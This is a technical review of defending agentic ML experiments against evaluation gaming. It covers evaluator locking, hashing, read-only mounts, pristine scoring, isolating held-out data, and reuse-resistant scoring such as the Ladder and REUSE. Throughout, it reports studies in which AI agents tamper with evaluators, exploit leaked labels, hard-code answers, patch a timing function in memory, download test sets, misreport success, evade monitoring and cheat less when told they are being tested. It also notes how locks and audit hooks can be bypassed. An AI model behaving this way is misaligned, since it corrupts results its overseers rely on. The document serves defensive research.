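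Another reason for caution is that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post its author calls very tentative, reports the effect of adding one line to a test environment's prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. On a separate benchmark still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models were level on Gray Swan's test.

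*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2%, with a similar rate for severe evasion of monitoring. Few of those sessions are likely to have given the agent a test file and a score to raise, so these rates don't measure how often agents tamper with evaluations when they have the chance.

Even a low rate of false scores can do damage when a team runs many experiments and keeps the best. If the 0.8% figure carried over to training runs, and runs were independent, the chance of at least one false score in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Since false scores tend to be high, the team would be most likely to select a run that has one.

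### Why the studies disagree about leakage

| Study | Evaluator | Held-out data | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atinafu and Cohen | Editable in two of four regimes | Readable in two of four regimes | Edited the evaluator in half of episodes; no logged leakage attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Reached through a benchmark command | Labels in the workspace | Exploited the labels in 30% of runs |
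| Prasad and colleagues | Read-only | Labels in the workspace but forbidden | Cheated in 57.1% of verdicts, mostly through overlap between training and test data |
| Rank and colleagues | Editable but forbidden | Available online but forbidden | 23 contamination flags; evaluator tampering reported only in early versions |

The studies disagree partly because they made different shortcuts easy. Atinafu and Cohen gave the agent an evaluator it could edit. In AgentPressureBench and BAITBENCH, the labels or the data were the obvious shortcut, so a high rate of label use there does not show that agents prefer leakage to tampering. PostTrainBench comes closest to offering a free choice between the two, and its written rules prohibit both. In its later runs, the flags were for contaminated data and one substituted model.

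The models differ too. LLaMA 3.3 70B, roughly ten times the size of Atinafu and Cohen's larger backbone, never exploited the labels in AgentPressureBench, while the strongest GPT agents did so almost every time. Using held-out data takes more understanding of the task than overwriting an evaluation script, because the agent has to notice the file, work out what its columns mean and connect them to the training or prediction code. For this reason alone, a study of small models could easily find many evaluator edits and no leakage.

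The studies also count different things. Atinafu and Cohen's logs record leakage only when training code opens a test file in the workspace, so they would miss the downloaded and hard-coded test questions found in PostTrainBench, and the labels that GPT agents copied at prediction time. Agents in AgentPressureBench had up to 30 rounds. The GPT and Claude agents that exploited the labels began doing so around rounds 10 and 12 on average, so a shorter experiment would have missed many of them.

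A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no contamination flags in PostTrainBench but was judged to have cheated in 62.2% of verdicts in BAITBENCH. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag in PostTrainBench but exploited the labels in 91.2% of its AgentPressureBench runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tool-use tasks on which 13 frontier models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. It still exploited the labels at least once when pressed by the insistent user in Chen and colleagues' study.

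A team that wants to know which lock matters most must therefore test its own agents in its own workspace, with the prompt, tools and number of rounds it will use. It can run them in a disposable copy under the mutable regime, log every edit and file read, and count attempts separately for each route and agent design. It should then repeat the test with the evaluator locked. Atinafu and Cohen's small agents did not switch to leakage when the lock made tampering useless, but a stronger agent might if it sees that its edits do not change the score.

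Tampering and test-data leakage need different treatment. Suppose agents tamper with the evaluator in 50 runs out of 100 and leak test data in 5. Scoring with a pristine copy of the evaluator removes all 50 false scores, but the 5 leaked runs keep their inflated scores and move to the top of the ranking. Once the evaluator is locked, how far the team can trust its best result depends on the leakage rate, and the evidence does not support assuming that this rate is zero for current models.

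## Locking the evaluator

Scoring with an unmodified copy of `evaluate.py` works only if the copy includes everything the script depends on. An evaluation script usually imports metric code, reads a configuration file, opens the test split and calls several libraries. A change to any of these can alter the score.

The five steps of the locking procedure detect, prevent or neutralise an agent's edits. Detecting an edit leaves a record of it, but the score may still be false. If a step prevents an edit, the edit fails, whereas a neutralised edit succeeds but has no effect on the official score.

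| Step | Effect on a change | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List everything that affects the score | None by itself | Anything missing from the list |
| 2. Record hashes | Detects | Unlisted files, changes in memory |
| 3. Make the files read-only | Prevents | Added files, changes in memory |
| 3 (alternative). Restore the files before scoring | Neutralises | Added files, changes in memory |
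| 4. Score from a pristine copy | Neutralises | Agent code that runs inside the scoring process |
| 5. Take the result from that process alone | Neutralises | Evaluator bugs, train/test leakage |

### The procedure, step by step

#### 1. List everything that affects the score

Besides the evaluator, the reference metric, the test labels and the stored result, the list of files to lock for an image-classification task needs to include the test images, the code that loads and resizes them, the installed libraries, and any configuration file that names the test split. Some of these can be found from import statements, and most of the rest by tracing every file the evaluator opens during one run before an agent has touched the workspace.

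The list should not include anything the agent is supposed to change. This is awkward in practice, because an evaluator is easiest to write if it loads the model through the agent's own code. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a system that has turned 1,000 machine-learning papers into research tasks for agents. Its evaluators read a method's outputs and never call the method's code. A simple test for any workspace is whether deleting the agent's method folder would change the score of existing outputs. If it would, the evaluator depends on something the agent controls.

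Scientist World enforces part of this rule with a script that checks that the evaluation and data code import nothing from the method folder, and that every local import leads to a file under version control. An import check can miss other kinds of dependency. In one task, the AI agents that built the environment had written an evaluator that loaded a specific model's checkpoint (its saved weights) without importing anything from the method folder. Another agent, assigned to audit the finished task, found the problem and rewrote the evaluator to score a file of predictions instead.

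#### 2. Record hashes

The runner hashes every file on the list before the agent starts, stores the hashes where the agent cannot write, and checks the files against them before scoring.

Suppose that `evaluate.py` reads the name of the split to score from `eval_config.json`. During a long run, an agent changes that entry from the test split to the validation split to check its progress, then mistakenly leaves it there. Because the agent has been choosing between models by validation accuracy, its final model scores higher on the validation split (0.86) than on the test split (0.82). The evaluator prints 0.86 and labels it test accuracy.

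| File | Hash before the run | Hash after the run |
|---|---|---|
| `evaluate.py` | 3f9a… | 3f9a… |
| `eval_config.json` | b217… | 90ce… |

A team that hashes only the script sees no change and accepts 0.86. If it also hashes the configuration file, it will detect the change, but it still has to run the evaluator with the original file to get 0.82.

A longer list of hashed files does not solve every problem, because hashes describe files on disk and scoring happens in memory. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a case from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 tricked a scoring pipeline by replacing a timing function in the running program. Such a change can leave every file's hash the same. Atinafu and Cohen list metric manipulation that preserves hashes among the attacks their regimes may not stop. They leave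 integrity checks on configuration files, checkpoints and the software environment to future work.

Hashes also cannot detect cheating that leaves the evaluator unchanged. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems on which agents can cheat by editing the test files or hard-coding the expected answers. It detects edits to the test files but also uses held-out tests and language-model judges, because a hard-coded answer changes only the agent's own code.

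#### 3. Make the files read-only, or restore them before scoring

Read-only access prevents edits as long as the agent cannot lift the restriction. An agent that runs under the account that owns the files can usually change their permissions, so the operator should assign the files to a different account or mount them read-only from outside the container. The folder must be read-only too, since an agent with write access to it can often replace the files inside. An evaluator that writes temporary files next to its own code will then crash, so it needs a separate output folder.

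A written ban on tampering is not a substitute for locking the evaluator. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* reports experiments in which four frontier models worked on a simple sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, agents often hacked the evaluation to pass the tests, sometimes even though the prompt explicitly forbade it.

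The alternative is to let the agent edit the evaluator, then restore the original files before scoring. This suits work where the agent has a good reason to change its local copy, for example to print the items the model gets wrong. However, restoring the original files does not remove files the agent has added, and an added file can change what the evaluator imports.

#### 4. Score from a pristine copy

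Scoring in a new directory solves the problem of added files. The runner starts with an empty directory and an unmodified software environment. It copies in the evaluator, its configuration and the test split from a source the agent has never been able to write to, then adds only the agent's submission. Changes elsewhere in the workspace do not affect the score, even if nobody noticed them.

If the runner takes each "pristine" copy of the evaluator from the previous run's workspace, one altered file will affect every later score. Copying from a fixed version in a repository that agents cannot write to avoids this.

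The submission also has to stop changing before scoring starts. Otherwise a process that the agent left running could alter the model or its predictions during scoring, and the score would not reflect any single version.

#### 5. Take the result from that process alone

The scoring process should write its result where the agent cannot edit it, and the team should ignore every other score, including those in the workspace's log and the agent's summary. Atinafu and Cohen's runner does this in its locked regimes by setting the reported metric to the trusted value.

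The process must also calculate the score itself. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which agents repeatedly improve solutions to optimisation problems. Its basic grader template runs the agent's program and converts the printed output into the score, so the number comes from the agent's code however well the operator protects the grader. The framework's grader for the Erdős minimum overlap problem, a mathematical problem, instead checks that the submitted function satisfies the constraints and recomputes the quantity that the agent is trying to minimise. The equivalent in a machine-learning workspace is to accept predictions from the agent and calculate the accuracy from them.

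Some evaluators have to run the agent's code, for example to load a model with an unusual architecture. That code should run in a separate process that receives the inputs but not the labels and returns only predictions. This also prevents cases like the replaced timing function, because the agent's code cannot alter functions inside the process that calculates the score.

### Test access in ImpossibleBench

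ImpossibleBench, published in October 2025, compared agents with full, read-only and no access to the evaluator. It used software tasks rather than model training, with unit tests as the evaluator. Zhong and colleagues took problems from two established coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one problem, the specification implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. The prompt told agents to follow the specification and to stop if they found a flawed test, so any agent that passed had cheated.

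The access experiment used 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, and by default they could read and edit the test files. In the version where two tests required contradictory results, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating. The few remaining passes seem to have come mostly from agents that wrote unusually permissive code in case the tests checked for something unexpected. But agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks when they could not see the tests, probably because tests show what the code has to do in more detail than the task description.

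Read-only access restored performance on the solvable tasks and stopped agents from gaining anything by editing the tests. In this setting, Zhong and colleagues also reverted any modified tests before scoring. Read-only access did not stop agents from special-casing, in which their code recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer, or from redefining equality for an object so that every comparison comes out true.

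The amount of cheating that remains under a read-only rule depends on the model. With full access, edits to the tests accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating. GPT-5 used each of four methods more than 14% of the time, so the three methods other than editing made up at least 42% of its cheating. If agents that would have edited the tests stopped cheating instead, Claude Opus 4.1's rate would fall from 50% to about 10% or less (0.21 × 50%), while GPT-5's would stay at 23% or more (0.42 × 54%). These are rough estimates, since the breakdown of methods pools two agent set-ups, and an agent that can't edit the tests may well cheat another way.

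All of these models are more than a year old, so their cheating rates are weak evidence about current ones. The limits of read-only files depend much less on the model. BenchShield found that read-only mounting would close only about a third of the relevant routes, which is further evidence of those limits.

In a machine-learning workspace, an evaluator lock is the closest equivalent of read-only tests, and a full lock is the closest equivalent of hidden tests. The loss of honest performance should be smaller in model training, because an agent can get feedback from the validation split instead.

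### Two working designs

CORAL and Scientist World both keep the official evaluator away from the agent, but CORAL uses it throughout the search, while Scientist World uses it only after the agent has finished.

When a CORAL run starts, the system copies the grader into a private folder that agents cannot access. To get a score, an agent calls `coral eval` with a short description of what it changed. The system saves the agent's code as a commit (a permanent snapshot in version control) and runs the private grader in a child process with a time limit, 300 seconds by default. It returns a score with written feedback. A submission that exceeds the limit gets no score.

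Agents can call the command as often as they like. In one run, four agents made 596 submissions while trying to speed up a small computing kernel. Unlimited submissions are reasonable when the score measures the real goal, such as the number of processor cycles a program needs. They are much riskier when the score comes from a fixed test split, because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels.

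A team copying CORAL's design should put the private folder behind a separate account or container, because a command that an agent launches normally runs with the agent's own permissions. CORAL also stores its score records in a shared folder, where agents use ordinary reading and writing tools to learn from each other's attempts. The team should therefore keep its own record elsewhere, or rescore the winning commit before reporting the result.

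In Scientist World, the agent works with a visible evaluator and its data, both read-only. It can write to its method folder, its run scripts, a scratch folder and a scoring folder. The held-out evaluator and test files are not in the workspace. The agent has up to 200 turns and 30 GPU-hours to develop its method.

When the agent signals that it has finished, a program outside the workspace checks that the visible scores are complete. The system then mounts the method folder read-only so that the agent cannot adjust the method in response to the held-out test. Next, it restores the held-out evaluator from a clean clone of the repository and runs it.

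The visible scores have weaker protection. A task's final score averages the visible and held-out results, but the visible results are in the scoring folder, which the agent can edit. The check that Lu and colleagues describe confirms that every required metric is present but doesn't verify its value. Rerunning the visible evaluator from the clean clone after the freeze would fix this. It should also take little compute, because Scientist World's evaluators mostly score outputs that already exist.

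| | CORAL | Scientist World |
|---|---|---|
| Official evaluator while the agent works | In a private folder | Not in the workspace |
| Feedback during the search | Official score after every submission | Scores on the visible split only |
| What the system freezes | A commit for each submission | The method folder, once the agent has finished |
| Part that needs extra protection | Score records in a shared folder | Visible scores in a writable folder |

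Scientist World's order of events is safer to copy for training models against a fixed test split. CORAL's design is better suited to open-ended optimisation, where agents need the official score to make progress.

### When the locked evaluator is wrong

A lock protects an evaluator's bugs along with the rest of its code. Qu and colleagues took the evaluators for five systems tasks from an earlier project and had to correct four of them. One, for placing AI models on graphics processors, skipped any test case on which the submitted program crashed, so a program that failed on all the hard cases could get an excellent average on the easy ones. Another evaluator, for scheduling database transactions, used the formula

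score = 1,000,000 / (1 + total running time)

whether or not the schedule was valid. CORAL's result of 4,566 on the corrected task corresponds to a running time of about 218. Under the original evaluator, an invalid schedule that ignored conflicts between transactions and finished in 100 would have scored 9,901, more than twice as much.

None of the five steps catches a bug that was already in the evaluator when it was locked. The hashes match, and the pristine copy still computes the wrong number. Such bugs are best found before locking, by scoring submissions whose correct results are known, such as random predictions, an empty file, a program that crashes and an answer that breaks the rules. Scientist World's instructions to its builders include a check of this kind with a trivial baseline.

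Other failures penalise honest work. A required package may be missing when the evaluator runs, or the evaluator may require a different prediction format from the one the agent used. The agent could fix either problem quickly in an unlocked workspace, but under a lock it may be unable to get a score for a good model.

If the held-out evaluation crashes, Scientist World gives the agent five repair turns to install missing packages or regenerate its output files, while the method and the evaluator both stay read-only. If that fails, the agent gets three more turns in which it can also edit its method to fix a mismatch with the evaluator, under a prompt with stricter honesty rules. The system again restores the evaluator and test data from the clean clone and keeps them read-only. It also flags these turns in the record, so a reviewer can check whether the agent repaired the interface or used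 the turns to improve its model.

Repair turns cannot fix a bug in the evaluator, because the agent never gets write access to it. The agent needs a way to report the bug to someone who can fix it. ImpossibleBench (Zhong and colleagues) tested letting agents end a run by flagging the task for human attention. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly. Every altered task in the benchmark was broken, so flagging one was always correct. In an ordinary workspace, some flags will be false alarms that someone has to spend time checking.

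When a flag is right, the operator should fix the evaluator outside the workspace, record new hashes and rescore every saved submission, because scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. Both designs make rescoring fairly easy, since CORAL saves a commit for each submission and Scientist World keeps every attempt in version control. Rescoring corrects the ranking, but it cannot recover the effort that agents put into exploiting the bug. If the best submissions turn out to be invalid schedules, the team will have to run the search again.

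## Keeping held-out data from the agent: file reads and repeated scores

An agent can learn about held-out data by reading the files or by collecting scores computed from them. File restrictions can almost completely prevent an agent from reading the files. Limiting what it learns from scores is harder, because it needs some feedback to improve its model, and it sees the official score even under a full lock.

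### Path rules

Under train-side denial, the system checks a file's tag when the training script requests it and refuses if the tag is "test" or "leak". Atinafu and Cohen assigned tags with explicit path rules for each task, since their three tasks store data differently: credit risk in comma-separated tables, CIFAR-10 in its standard batch files and SST-2 in tab-separated text. For CIFAR-10, the rules could tag four of the five training batches as training data, the fifth as validation data and the test batch as test data.

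A path rule applies to whole files. If one table file holds every example, with a column naming the split, no path rule can let the agent read the training rows while blocking the test rows. The operator has to put the training and test rows in separate files before the agent starts.

The rules also protect only the paths they name. Preprocessing code often saves a converted copy of the whole dataset to speed up later runs, and if that copy has no tag, the training script can read the test examples in it. Copies also survive in version control. NIST describes agents working on SWE-bench Verified that found information about a codebase's future state by searching its git history. An agent could just as easily find test labels that someone committed by mistake and later deleted, so it should get a copy of the project without its history.

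It is safer to allow the agent access only to the training and validation folders, the installed libraries and a scratch folder than to list forbidden paths. If a held-out file is missing from a list of forbidden paths, it leaks and probably nobody will notice, whereas a file missing from the allowed list causes a failed read, which someone will notice.

### Three strengths of enforcement

| Enforcement | Reads it stops | What it leaves open |
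|---|---|---|
| Check inside the Python process | Reads through Python's own file functions | Subprocesses, compiled libraries, code that disables the check |
| Operating-system permissions | All reads by the restricted account or process | Copies in readable folders, an agent with administrator rights |
| No held-out data in the workspace | All local reads | Public copies, the model's memory |

#### A check inside the Python process

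Atinafu and Cohen's system monitors file operations from within the process that runs the episode. This is easy to add and gives a useful log, but it can miss reads by subprocesses. Atinafu and Cohen suggest sandboxing or tracing system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) to cover those reads.

Such reads can happen without any attempt to evade the check. Training code may start separate worker processes to load data, or call an external program to unpack an archive. Compiled libraries can open files without going through the Python functions that the check monitors.

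Python's built-in mechanism for this kind of monitoring is the audit hook, a function that runs whenever the program takes certain actions, such as opening a file. According to *PEP 578*, the proposal that introduced audit hooks, a program cannot remove a hook after adding it, but a hook added from Python code covers only the current interpreter. Python's developers later added a warning to the documentation that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added this way (*Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, 2022). An in-process check is good for catching accidents and recording attempts, but not reliable for more than that.

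#### Operating-system permissions

The operating system can enforce the same rule from outside the process. The operator makes a separate account the owner of the test folder and runs the agent and its training code under an account that cannot read it. The kernel then blocks any attempt to read the folder, whether it comes from Python, a compiled library or a subprocess.

Creating accounts usually takes administrator rights, which researchers on a shared cluster may not have. On Linux, they can instead use Landlock, which is available even to unprivileged processes (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A process can use it to restrict itself and its future children (linuxmanpag.es, *landlock(7)*), which covers the subprocesses that an in-process check can miss. A runner can therefore apply the restriction just before it starts the training script.

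An agent with real administrator rights inside a container can usually read any file there, whatever account owns it, so file permissions can't be relied on to protect held-out labels. Agents often ask for these rights to install packages, and a team that grants them should keep the labels outside the container.

#### Leaving the data out

If the held-out labels are not in the workspace, the agent can't read them there through a gap in the file rules. The grader then has to run elsewhere, usually in a separate container.

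*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* describes a system that checks the size, checksum and row count of every supplied file before each attempt, and does not start if a label column appears among the test features. Another check inside the container fails the attempt if any withheld file is present. The researchers audited 517 attempts and found eight in which the agent had asked for a withheld file, either the published results or the trivial predictor used for comparison, but the file was absent each time.

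Removing the local copy of held-out data does little good if the agent can download another. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's research agent of the same name on 20 research tasks and then audited its code by hand. The agent beat the best recorded result on 11 tasks, but five of those wins had integrity problems. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, it had downloaded the public dataset and used the answers, scoring a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. On a pronoun-resolution task, in all three runs that beat the record, the agent had downloaded and trained on the data the benchmark used for testing.

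The baseline study avoids this by cutting off the network except for a connection to the language model's provider. It also excludes pretrained weights, because a public model may have been trained on the test split. The agent's language model may also have been trained on it, and no file or network rule can change that. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), the researcher assembled the held-out data only after the agent had finished, so it never existed in the working directory. The paper still calls the result "a guardrail rather than proof", because the model's training data may include information about the period the held-out data covers. Data collected after the model's training cutoff would be better evidence, where a team can get it.

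### Test inputs and the switch to evaluation

Some tasks require the agent to submit predictions for the test items, so it needs the test inputs, but not their labels. The inputs can still reveal the labels. In the baseline study, the test rows are in random order so that a row's position doesn't reveal its label. The researchers also dropped one task from a comparison because the number of times a row was repeated in the test file revealed its label.

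Agents can also make legitimate use of unlabelled test inputs during training. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* lists this among the limits of its design, since agents can use the test features to normalise data or learn from unlabelled examples. Whether that counts as leakage depends on what the score is for. If the model only ever has to label this batch, using the inputs this way is fair. If the score is supposed to predict performance on next month's data, the agent should submit a prediction program, and the runner should supply the inputs after training ends.

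When training and evaluation happen on the same machine, the runner has to change who can read the test split between the two phases. A sound order is:

1. The runner starts training under an account or Landlock policy that allows only the training and validation splits.
2. When training ends, the runner stops any processes left over from it and copies the model to a folder that the training account cannot write to.
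3. The runner starts the locked evaluator under another account, which can read the test split.
4. The evaluator keeps its temporary files and item-by-item results in a folder closed to the agent, and the runner passes on only the score.
5. Before the next round, the runner tries to open a test file from the training account and stops the run if the attempt succeeds.

The runner has to start the evaluator itself. If the training script starts it, as many research scripts do, the evaluator inherits the training script's restrictions and crashes because it cannot open the test data. Loosening the restrictions for both would fix the crash but would also let the training script read the test data.

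### How repeated scores inflate the best result

Suppose all of this works and the agent never sees a test label. It submits a model, receives an accuracy, and tries again.

With 1,000 test items and a true accuracy of 0.90, the standard error of one score is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095.

A typical score therefore misses the true value by about one percentage point. Now suppose the agent submits 100 models, all with a true accuracy of 0.90, and their scores vary independently. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best model would score about 0.924. That is 2.4 points above its true accuracy, even though nobody cheated and every score was computed correctly.

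| Equally good submissions | Expected inflation, 1,000 test items | Expected inflation, 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

These figures assume that the models' scores are independent, so they are too high for most real searches. All the models are tested on the same items, and similar models tend to get the same ones wrong. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half, which reduces it to 1.2 points for 100 submissions on 1,000 items.

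An agent that learns from its test scores can make those scores less reliable. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this effect from the luck of picking a winner and from the errors that accumulate over many tests. Standard statistical corrections handle the other two problems, but they assume that nobody used the test set to design the candidates, which is false when an agent reads a score and adjusts its next model.

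*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much repeated scoring can inflate the best score. When k independent submissions are scored on the same n items, the inflation from chance is on the order of √(log k / n). An analyst who deliberately combines information from the scores can raise it to the order of √(k/n). For 100 submissions and 1,000 items, ignoring constants, the inflation is about 0.07 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. In the paper's simulation, the labels were coin flips, so no submission could do better than 50% on new data, yet a conventional leaderboard with 4,000 labels reported a large improvement. The competition site Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to prevent this.

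### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. The score they use is loss, which for a classifier is the share of items it gets wrong, so lower is better.

1. The operator chooses a step size, written η (eta), and sets the best released loss to infinity.
2. The system computes the loss of each new submission on the held-out data.
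3. If the loss is below the best released value by more than η, the system rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and releases it. This becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise the system repeats the old best value.

For example, with a step size of 0.01:

| Submission | Actual loss | Condition for a new release | Released loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | None | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.113 | Below 0.11 | 0.12 |
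| 3 | 0.104 | Below 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.097 | Below 0.09 | 0.10 |

Submissions 2 and 4 were each slightly better than the previous best, but the agent learns only that they did not improve on it by the required step, so it cannot build on small differences that may be due to chance.

#### The error bound

The bound concerns the gap between the released value and the true loss of the best submission so far. After t submissions, for any ε > 0,

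P(gap > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

The term −2ε²n comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n items is likely to stray from its true value for one model fixed in advance. The other terms account for the agent's ability to adapt. Loss lies between 0 and 1 and each release lowers it by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η releases. The agent learns about the held-out data only from the timing of those releases and the values they contain. Only a limited number of such histories are possible, each leads to a particular sequence of models, and the bound covers all of them at once.

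A smaller step gives more precise scores but allows more releases. With the best step size η, the error after k submissions is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly as k increases. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n).

The guarantee is weak for a workspace of ordinary size. With 1,000 test items, 100 submissions and 95% confidence, the best step size is about 0.1 and the formula gives an error of up to 0.33, so a released accuracy of 0.90 could mean a true accuracy of 0.57. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 280,000 items. The bound holds for any possible strategy, so it is a poor guide to what a typical agent will do.

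#### The version for practical use

Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed step size. It compares the new model's loss with the previous best model's loss on each item, computes the standard deviation s of the differences, and releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n.

Suppose a new model corrects 30 of the old model's errors on 1,000 items but makes 20 new ones. The net gain is 1.0 point and the threshold is about 0.7 points, so the system releases the score. If it had corrected only 26, with the same 20 new errors, the gain of 0.6 points would have been just below the threshold. The rule is roughly equivalent to a significance test at the 15% level. Blum and Hardt say that using the test this way is heuristic, because it ignores adaptation and the number of tests.

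In a replay of 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle. The competition had 3,600 items behind its public leaderboard and 8,400 behind its private one. This suggests that the Ladder does little to distort rankings, but the competition had shown little overfitting even without it, so there was little for the Ladder to prevent.

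Agents working in parallel need to share one Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant holds M accounts, the test data needed for a given error grows in proportion to M. Ten agents that each have their own Ladder and share what they learn are in the same position as one participant with ten accounts.

### Returning less than a score

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's answer to one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. They tested it with agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets, from census tables to language modelling. The validation examples stayed outside the workspace, and agents could reach them only through an evaluation command. On all eight datasets, agents that received one bit matched or slightly outperformed agents that received the full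 score, as measured on separate held-out data.

Their version also makes the guarantee much tighter by limiting a run in advance to 50 submissions and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation items, the 95% margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 1,000 items, the same formula gives 5.3 and 10.5 points, which is still wide but at most a third of the original Ladder's 33 points.

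Sun and colleagues went further with a method called REUSE, which tells the agent only whether a proposed change was accepted. It ignores test items on which the old and new models do equally well and counts the new model's wins on the rest. The number of wins required rises as the search goes on, because the set of possible histories grows. In one example, the overall error level is 5%, each round has eight candidates, and half of each error allowance is reserved for estimating the size of the gain. A candidate that performs differently from the current model on 100 items must then win at least 67 of them in round 1, and at least 88 in round 50 if three changes have been accepted by then.

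In their experiment, a small language model spent 200 rounds improving a classifier of forest cover types, with 30 runs per method. The model received ordinary feedback from a development set of 20,000 examples, and each method used a separate evaluation set of 2,000 to decide which changes to keep. The usual practice of keeping the best-scoring candidate accepted about 390 changes over the 30 runs, 75 of which brought no real improvement, and overstated the total gain by 0.43 points. REUSE accepted about a quarter as many changes, all of them real improvements, and overstated its total gain by 0.05 points, which is within the margin of error.

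The final models still improved by about the same amount, with accuracy rising 7.04 points under the usual practice and 7.02 with REUSE. The false changes wasted effort and made the record of progress unreliable, but they did not noticeably harm the final models. A cruder correction, which divided the error allowance equally among all possible tests, also avoided false changes but improved accuracy by only 2.35 points because it rejected too many good changes.

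### AIRA2's Hidden Consistent Evaluation

AIRA2 controls the data and the scoring instead of reducing the score to a yes or no. It runs eight workers in parallel, each with its own GPU, and a central orchestrator program decides which earlier solutions they should modify or combine. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call its evaluation procedure Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

Before the search begins, the operators divide the labelled data once and use the same division for every candidate and every run:

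| Share of labelled data | Purpose | What the agents see |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Training | Examples and labels |
| 10% | Guiding the search | The resulting score, but no labels |
| 10% | Choosing the final submission | Neither labels nor scores |

The original test set stays separate from all three. When a worker submits a solution, the orchestrator scores it in another container, and agents never report their own metrics. After the search ends, the system chooses the final submission by its score on the last 10%, which had no influence on the search. The drawback is that a fifth of the labelled data never contributes to training, because the system does not retrain the chosen model on everything afterwards.

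The researchers tested the procedure by removing it. They did three 72-hour runs on each of 30 Kaggle competitions and measured percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place and 0 is last.

| Mean percentile rank after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

In these results, the difference is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4 and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both sets of figures show a large difference, and each result has a standard error of about four points. Without the procedure, the extra two days of computing brought no improvement.

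It is harder to say which part of the procedure helped. In the comparison runs, agents chose their own validation splits, wrote their own scoring code and reported their own results. The full procedure makes four changes at the same time: it fixes the splits, moves the scoring outside, hides the labels and adds a separate selection set. Any one of these changes could account for most of the gain.

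Faulty scoring code is a likely cause. In one competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an agent's code stored the correct answers as text but told the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned a perfect loss of 0.0 for any predictions. A search that relies on this score will keep that solution as its best, because no valid solution can beat a loss of zero. External scoring prevents this even if the labels aren't hidden.

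### Was it noise or overfitting?

Earlier studies had found that research agents' results got worse when they searched for longer, and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was evaluation noise, meaning lucky splits and faulty scores. Their best evidence is that, in runs with the full procedure, choosing the final model by its score on the 10% that guided the search made very little difference compared with choosing it on the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted to the 10% that guided the search, choosing on it should have worked much worse. The test results also kept improving throughout the 72 hours.

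The apparent conflict between the AIRA2 result and the theory of repeated scores is mostly a difference in terminology. Keeping a solution because it happened to get an easy split is the same selection effect as in the best-of-100 calculation. When each candidate chooses its own split, the luck in the candidates' scores is close to independent. A fixed split gives all the candidates the same easy and hard items, so much of the luck cancels out when the system compares them. The AIRA2 result is what the calculation would predict for highly correlated scores.

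Theory and experience differ mainly on the adaptive effect. Bertran and colleagues also found that validation and held-out results stayed close over searches of up to several hundred steps, even with full scores. They think this is because good strategies are simple. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given only a 32-token description of a strategy, without access to the validation data, came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A description that short can hold little detail about individual validation items. The worst-case analyst in Blum and Hardt's proof, by contrast, ignores the task and studies only the scores.

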